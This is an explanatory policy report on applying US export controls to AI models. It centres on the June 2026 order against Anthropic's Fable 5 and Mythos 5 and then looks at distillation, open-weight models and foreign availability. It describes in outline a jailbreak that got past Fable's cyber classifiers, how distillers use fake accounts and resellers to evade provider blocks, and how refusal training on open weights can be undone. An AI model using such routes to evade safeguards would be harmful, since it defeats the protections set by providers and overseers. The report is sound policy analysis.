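# Designing Export Controls on AI Models and Building the Capacity to Run Them Consistently

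## What export controls are and how they apply to AI models

Export controls are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign people. States use them to keep militarily useful things away from rivals, weapons programs and terrorists while allowing ordinary trade. They typically cover machine tools, chemicals, radars, computer chips and the engineering knowledge behind them. In June 2026 the United States became the first country known to apply such controls to a commercial AI model already in public use. The rules it used were designed mostly for items that move from one country to another.

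### The statute, the agency and the regulations

The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (ECRA) is the legal basis for US controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In it, Congress allowed restrictions on an item if the item would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US national security, or if the restriction would significantly further US foreign policy or meet an international obligation. The act also lists more specific purposes, such as limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction and denying tools to anyone trying to disrupt critical infrastructure.

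Congress also set limits on the policy. The government may use controls only after weighing their effect on the US economy, and it must keep checking whether they harm American leadership in science and manufacturing. It should prefer controls that several countries adopt together, because Congress found that a control by one country alone generally works less well when the item is widely available abroad. The extent to which buyers can get a comparable item from sources the control does not reach is called foreign availability. Congress also wanted the system to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" yet flexible enough to meet new threats. These demands often conflict for AI models, though they are fairly easy to reconcile when a technology changes slowly.

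The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the statute. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issues licenses under them, investigates violations and pursues criminal and administrative penalties. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, BIS also checks on foreign buyers, before granting a license or after a shipment, and maintains blacklists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy. The State Department separately licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

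According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are made with certain American technology. They exclude published information and most published software. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, and BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification* notes that most US commercial exports don't need one.

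### Two routes to a license requirement

The first route is the Commerce Control List, which BIS divides into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Each category has the same five groups: equipment, production and test gear, materials, software, and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use an item. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which places the item on the list and determines which destinations need a license. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. In 2B001, the 2 stands for materials processing, the B for production and test equipment, and the last three digits for national security as the main reason for control. Each reason for control corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. An X where that column meets the destination's row means the exporter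 needs a license.

An item that falls under the EAR but has no entry on the Commerce Control List gets the catch-all label EAR99. BIS can also give an item a temporary number while it decides on a permanent one.

The second route depends on the buyer and the purpose instead of the item's place on the list. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* summarizes ten general prohibitions, seven of which apply to all items under the EAR, including those in the EAR99 basket. These seven forbid, for example, unlicensed exports to prohibited end users or for prohibited end uses, and dealings that breach an order denying someone export privileges. One set of these rules, in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), restricts a list of items when they are for military use or military users in countries including China, Burma and Nicaragua.

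Under the same part of the EAR, BIS can send an is-informed letter to notify one company that it now needs a license for specified transactions. The letter is confidential and may come without warning. The June 2026 order took this form, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes.

A license exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a license. Exceptions mostly apply to license requirements that come from the list, and generally not to the prohibitions on users, uses and other activities.

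### One machine tool, from classification to decision

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a factory in Chad, the country BIS uses in its worked example. The machine moves along five axes at once, which lets it cut complicated shapes in a single pass.

The manufacturer must classify the machine, either on its own or by asking BIS, which has a duty to answer. A wrong classification does not excuse a missing license. Entry 2B001 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, covers five-axis milling machines according to how precisely they return to the same point from the same direction. If an axis is less than a meter long, the limit is 0.9 micrometers. The entry also specifies that, to get a figure for a whole product line, the manufacturer tests five machines under an international standard and averages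 the results.

If the answer is 0.8 micrometers, the machine belongs in 2B001, which is controlled for national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism reasons. At 1.5 micrometers on every axis, it would belong in 2B201 instead, and the national security reason would no longer apply. 2B001 also excludes some machines because of what they make, such as special-purpose tools limited to dental prostheses or crankshafts.

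The manufacturer next checks the destination. Chad has an X in the national security column that applies to 2B001, and one X is enough to require a license. The manufacturer then looks for an exception. Many entries allow exceptions for low-value shipments or shipments to a designated group of countries, but 2B001 allows neither. Other exceptions in the EAR depend on particular circumstances, and an ordinary sale to a factory may well not qualify for any of them.

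The manufacturer therefore applies for a license. By now it should also know who will receive the machine and what they will do with it, since either can block a sale that the list would allow. BIS reviews the application with other departments and approves it, denies it or returns it without action. An approval can carry conditions, and BIS may later send someone to check that the machine is where it should be. The factory may need a separate license to resell the machine, whether to a company in another country (a "reexport") or to a new user inside Chad (an "in-country transfer").

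### Where the steps become unclear for an AI model

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are its closest equivalent to a physical machine. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine) can run the model. The weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others.

The first difficulty in applying export controls to AI models is classifying them. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule contained a control number for model weights, 4E091, which put them under computers and technology. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, and it does not enforce the entry. Items without an entry default to EAR99, a category to which the country chart does not apply. A new entry would need an equivalent of the 0.9-micrometer limit for machine tools: a property of models that predicts danger, and a standard way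 to measure it. The machine-tool rules call for a builder whose product falls just short of the limit to reaffirm its accuracy every eighteen months, but AI developers can replace a model several times in that period.

Destination is even harder to determine for an AI model. A milling machine shipped to Chad stays there until someone moves it, but a company's model can answer questions from dozens of countries at once while its weights remain on a server in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difference as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

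AI models also have far more users and uses to check. A machine-tool maker can investigate one factory and ask what it produces, but Reddie points out that a single model can support scientific research, software development, cyber operations and military planning across thousands or millions of users. A control on use therefore depends heavily on the provider to identify its customers, watch for suspicious activity and decide when to intervene, even though it could lose sales by being strict. If the weights have gone abroad, inspecting the buyer is of little help, because finding one copy on a server reveals little about whether others exist.

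### How a model can reach a foreigner

The plainest way for a model to cross a border is for someone to copy its weights. A company might send the files to a data center it runs overseas, license them to a foreign customer, or lose them to a thief. The recipient can then run the model without the developer's help, study it, and train it further, including in ways that remove its safeguards. This form of transfer most resembles shipping a machine abroad, except that the sender still has the original and the recipient can make more copies.

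Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so there is no list of buyers to check and no practical way to contain the copies afterwards. Publication also changes how the rules apply, because the EAR exclude most published software and information.

Most users of the strongest commercial models have only hosted access, meaning they use the model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. They never see the weights, architecture or source code, and the provider can refuse their requests, record them, or close their accounts. There is disagreement about whether hosted access counts as an export.

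The word "release" adds to the confusion. AI companies use it to mean making a model available to users, which is better called a launch. In the EAR, it has the narrower meaning of disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, whether by letting that person inspect it or by talking or writing about it.

A model's outputs can cross borders even when its weights do not. Most outputs do not matter for export controls, though an answer could in principle contain information that someone needs to build a listed item. Outputs collected in bulk can also be used for distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign developer with enough accounts and enough questions can use distillation to reproduce some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek,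 have done this to its models. Distillation is laborious and only a partial substitute for obtaining the weights, but the provider cannot take back answers it has already sent.

Export controls can also apply to what AI companies share with their own staff. A foreign engineer at an American laboratory may handle the weights every day and know how the training worked. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code (the instructions that programmers write) to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, so a conversation in a California office can count as an export to India or France. The rule excludes object code, the version of a program that the computer runs. "Foreign person" broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent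 resident, along with companies incorporated abroad. When Commerce partly relaxed its June 2026 order, it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners, the term for organizations allowed to use a model before the public or without a license.

### How chip controls differ

The United States was already using export controls on hardware to slow the military use of AI abroad. In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and related items to China, with the stated aim of holding back China's military modernization and surveillance. It tightened those controls a year later through interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. One of them, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on November 17, 2023, a month before the deadline for comments.

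Chip controls restrict an input to AI development. They make it harder for a rival to train and run powerful models of its own, but they don't cover the models that American companies have already built. Chips also fit the older export control system better than model weights do. A chip has measurable performance and can be in only one place at a time, so a smuggler has to move every chip a buyer wants, but needs to copy a model's weights only once. Hosted access is easier to withdraw than chips, because a provider can cut off a customer abroad within minutes, while a chip keeps working for whoever has it.

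## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

### From restricted access to a public launch

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was on poor terms with the US government well before the order. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was still challenging that designation in court in June.

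In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought it too risky to sell to the public. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, which let chosen organizations look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the group began with twelve American technology and financial firms, then took in about forty more US software companies in consultation with security agencies. The administration next approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more.

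One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the growing list damaged security officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. If the report is right, some officials already wanted emergency controls, and the events of June 11 and 12 gave them an occasion to act.

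On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same newer model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block what looks like help with a cyberattack. Blocked requests went to Opus, a less capable Claude model, though at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to early Anthropic figures in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some distance from the dangerous abilities.

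A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a particular behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organizations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

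It is unclear whether the government had approved the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received approval to deploy Fable, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials had heard about the launch several times and had not objected.

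### The Amazon report and the 90 minutes

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In the week of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about this. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to go to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent the same day that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him too. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

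The two sides describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left them up. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

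According to Axios' timeline, the 90-minute deadline passed almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the letter took effect immediately. However, many later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the deadline to the letter.

### What the letter required

The government did not publish its order, but the contents are well documented because Bloomberg published the text on June 16, as Harvard Law Review notes. A US official also confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

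Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that until further notice the company had to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) specifies an "individually-validated license", so a general permission would not suffice. The requirement applied to all destinations and to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

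Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, the EAR provision behind the is-informed letter, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either ground supports what Commerce did.

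Reports on the letter seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports are consistent if he named a danger but offered no evidence for it. Anthropic described the letter that way the same day, writing that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

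### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. With penalties threatened and no grace period, the company switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. The change was presumably meant to let it separate users by nationality if it had to.

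Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew a total shutdown was the only way to comply and wanted that result. The circumstantial evidence for this is decent. Hours before the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down, and Transformer quotes an Axios report in which an official said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. No published document confirms the motive.

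### The government's account and Anthropic's

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

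Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to ordinary defensive work, in which the model read a body of code and looked for flaws to repair. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also objected to the standard. No developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so in Anthropic's view, recalling models over narrow ones would halt new launches across the industry.

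Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard and that Anthropic did not take the models down when officials asked. They disagree about how much warning the company had and, mainly, about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's evidence on how serious it was is fairly strong. The company names the models it tested. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the contents. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show her the report.

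The comparison with weaker models does not fully answer the officials' worry either. They told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, any gap in Fable's safeguards is alarming because of the capabilities those safeguards restrict, even if the first output obtained through the gap is harmless. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government could have tested that claim and published the result, but it released no technical evaluation to support its position.

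Other explanations have weaker support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out, but that is little evidence of why Commerce acted.

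### Costs to customers and defenders

Customers had no notice. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that had built products on it in its first three days lost access in one evening. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that many contracts offered little help, because service credits typically cover short outages and termination rights cover long ones. The eighteen-day suspension was too long for the first and too short for the second.

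The users who lost Mythos 5 were organizations searching for flaws in their own systems. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They wrote, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reported that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies abroad. Neither source gives a measure of the harm, such as a count of vulnerabilities that went unfixed.

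Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 and requested answers by June 26. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order and to know who had prepared them. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had applied the same standard to every model. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with the company, whether it had a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to restore access, and who would decide. The questions cover much of what Commerce had not disclosed.

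### The exemption of June 26 and the withdrawal of June 30

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday, but contacts continued. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5.

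Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex, to those entities' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under export control because the other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the copy obtained for Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

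Mythos 5 became available again before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. This was probably because Commerce could name the institutions that would use Mythos 5, while Fable was open to the general public.

To bring Fable back, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the technique described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The restored Fable is somewhat more restrictive, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to Opus 4.8.

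The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. But Anthropic's statement does not give the testers' methods or figures, and CAISI may not have had much time for the work. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, said the unit had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode.

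The government fully withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post from that day in which Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a license any longer. Anthropic's statement gives the same date, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. Semafor wrote on June 26 that the government had "lifted its block" on Mythos 5, but the letter of that date was only a partial exemption for one model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that on June 30 the government had "relaxed" the controls, which understates a full withdrawal.

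Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the license requirement. According to Spencer Fane's description of his June 30 letter, Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future launches, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider whether to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The detailed terms remain undisclosed, and the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls. Anthropic separately offered the government early access to its most capable future models and computing power for testing them. It no longer needed a license to give its remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad, access to Mythos 5, but it was still coordinating with officials on the timing.

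## Deciding what a control is for and what it should cover

The government gave several reasons for the June order that required different controls. A ban on particular users would address the fear of foreign military intelligence, and a shorter partner list would address the reported distrust of Anthropic's overseas partners. The jailbreak required better safeguards, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. A license requirement covering every foreigner did not address any of these concerns well.

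### Matching the aim to the target

A government might control a model for at least five reasons. Each has a place where officials or the developer can act most effectively, often somewhere other than the foreign user's account.

| Aim | Best place to act | What a license rule for foreign users misses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights | Security at the developer | Thieves, who do not apply for licenses |
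| Preventing misuse by criminals | Safeguards and monitoring on hosted access | Domestic criminals, and anyone with an open-weight model |
| Slowing military use by rivals | Weights, named users and chips | Front companies, and the rival's own models |
| Preventing distillation | Bulk collection of outputs | Accounts opened under false identities |
| Keeping a commercial lead | Chips | Competitors, who gain the customers it turns away |

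License requirements are most clearly unsuited to preventing theft. They stop a company from sending its weights abroad, but not a thief who breaks into a server or recruits an employee. BIS could do more by making good security a condition of a license. The deemed export rule lets officials screen foreign engineers who handle weights, but it also covers many people a laboratory needs and misses Americans who might steal. Biden-era officials exempted most emerging-technology controls from the rule because they worried about the effect on US business, according to a ChinaTalk discussion.

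The weights matter most for military use because an adversary who has them can run the model without restrictions, as a Just Security article on model outputs explains. A military user with a hosted account still depends on an American company. Chips limit how many models a military can train and how widely it can run them, but chip controls apply to shipments. In *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, Hamamoto (2026) cites a 2009 opinion in which BIS put renting out computing power outside the EAR. A Chinese company can therefore lawfully use advanced chips in a third country's data center.

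Protecting a commercial lead is an awkward aim for an export control. ECRA treats American technological leadership largely as something that controls might damage. Chip controls may protect a lead by making rivals' training slower and more expensive, but blocking foreign sales of a finished model deprives its developer of income that could have paid for the next one.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

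A developer publishes weights by uploading the files to a site such as Hugging Face. Users download them, post copies elsewhere and make altered versions. Those copies still work if the developer later deletes the original files. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban accounts, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still has some effect after publication, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily.

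The US government, for example, has tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see or block the testers' requests. The model never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its control number, which Reddie attributes to this loss of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the system. But a stricter American rule would have had little effect on the strongest open-weight models, because they come from Chinese companies that do not seek BIS approval before publishing.

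In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something a developer or user must get from a supplier the government can reach.

One option is to require a license or test before an American developer publishes a model's weights. This could stop dangerous weights from getting out, subject to the legal exclusion for published material, but it would currently remove little from the world's supply of capable open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. If Amazon had never published Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded the better Chinese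 model.

Chip controls can constrain users who need a lot of computing power, but not those who need little. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. No chip control will keep that much computing away from a criminal. A military that wants to run thousands of copies of a model all day needs far more hardware, as does a laboratory training its next model.

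A third possible target for controls is American suppliers of other inputs. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Those firms are subject to US law, so a control on their services would be much easier to enforce than one on the finished weights. According to the report, much of China's apparent progress also rests on abilities extracted from American models, which would make hosted access the most important chokepoint.

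### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

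According to the agencies, the companies get around American providers' geographic restrictions by buying access through resellers called "transfer stations". Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. Some requests are designed to extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is richer training material than the answer alone.

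Individual accounts can look ordinary. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce.

The agencies recommended three immediate steps: detecting suspicious activity, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. None of these requires an export license. A licensing rule would add legal penalties, but distillers already break the terms of use under false names. Most of the burden would fall on providers and their honest customers, though the rule might deter resellers and cloud companies that do business in the United States.

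It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Part of the advisory's timeline conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The research institute Epoch AI lists GPT-5 as launching on August 7, 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it can't have done so in the period stated.

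The advisory also says that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it launched on July 16. Fable had been publicly available for only about nineteen days before that, because the June order interrupted access. Either a company can collect and train on a new model's outputs within weeks, or Fable contributed only to the last stage of K3's training. In the first case, even a short period of public access lets a competitor extract a good deal from a model.

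Epoch AI's estimates of training computation are consistent with distillation but do not prove it, because better algorithms would produce the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index less than six months after GPT-5's launch, with less than a tenth of the estimated training computation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) emphasizes better algorithms, describing laboratories that adapt to limited hardware by designing more efficient models.

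China's Commerce Ministry had already denied the accusation in July, when it concerned Kimi K3. The ministry claimed that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. The House Homeland Security Committee sided with the American agencies in its November report. The public evidence shows that distillation happens at scale, but not how much of China's progress it explains.

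### Whether a comparable model is available abroad

Under the EAR's foreign availability test, BIS asks whether a source outside the United States has an item of comparable quality, and whether buyers in the country concerned can get enough of it to make the control ineffective. Each part of this test takes investigation for a machine tool, but an open-weight model meets the availability and quantity parts almost automatically. Anyone with an internet connection can download as many copies as they like, so the argument is nearly all about quality.

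The gap in general ability is a few months. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, published in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The newest figure is Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A week earlier, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had warned of a lag of up to nine months. These figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show a clear trend.

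AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, the supposed subject of the June order, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 roughly matched models from four months earlier on short tasks and models from nearly seven months earlier on a long simulated attack. AISI cautioned that this gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

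Kimi K3 was an early test of that. Many users rated it at the frontier, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it outranked Fable 5 in front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. But K3 trailed the best models at hacking in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two governments' testers asked it to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's code engine. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

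In the long simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That is plausible, since a distiller cannot copy dangerous answers that the provider's safeguards have blocked.

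*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the June order was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This is right about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which Anthropic reproduced with weaker models, but doubtful about the abilities unique to Mythos, which K3 still lacked more than three months after Mythos Preview appeared. A foreign availability test should therefore check whether foreign models have the particular ability that worries officials, because a model that is an adequate substitute for web development may be a poor one for cyberattacks.

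### What three, six or twelve months of delay would cost

A control on hosted access gains time until the people it shuts out can get something comparable. Suppose an American developer operates on Anthropic's scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August, or about $5.4 billion a month. Suppose also that one new model earns half of that, with 40% of the model's revenue coming from abroad, and has 100 million foreign users. Those shares are invented for the example. A license requirement that shuts out every foreign user would then cost the developer about $1.1 billion a month in revenue.

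| Comparable model appears after | Revenue lost if BIS lifts the control then | Revenue lost if the control lasts a year | Cost per month of useful delay if it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.3 billion | $13 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 6 months | $6.5 billion | $13 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 12 months | $13 billion | $13 billion | $1.1 billion |

If BIS lifts the control as soon as a substitute appears, the loss is the same for each month of delay. If BIS reviews the control only once a year and the substitute arrives after three months, 100 million people go without the model for another nine months with no benefit to the government. Some of them will have moved to the rival product for good, so the loss is probably larger than the table shows.

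The cost also depends on whether the developer can distinguish foreign users from American ones. In June Anthropic could not, so it cut off access for everyone. In the example, cutting off everyone raises the loss to $2.7 billion a month, or $8.1 billion for a three-month delay. A rule limited to users in China would cost very little revenue, since American companies already restrict access there. Most of the expense would come from checking identities and catching resellers.

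On current evidence, a control on a generally capable model belongs in the three- or six-month row. A control on the most advanced cyber abilities might last longer. Either estimate is a maximum for a rival government, which may have better models than its companies publish.

The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Three months could be very useful for that. But if a control also takes the model away from defenders, as the June order did, they can't use it to fix those weaknesses during the delay.

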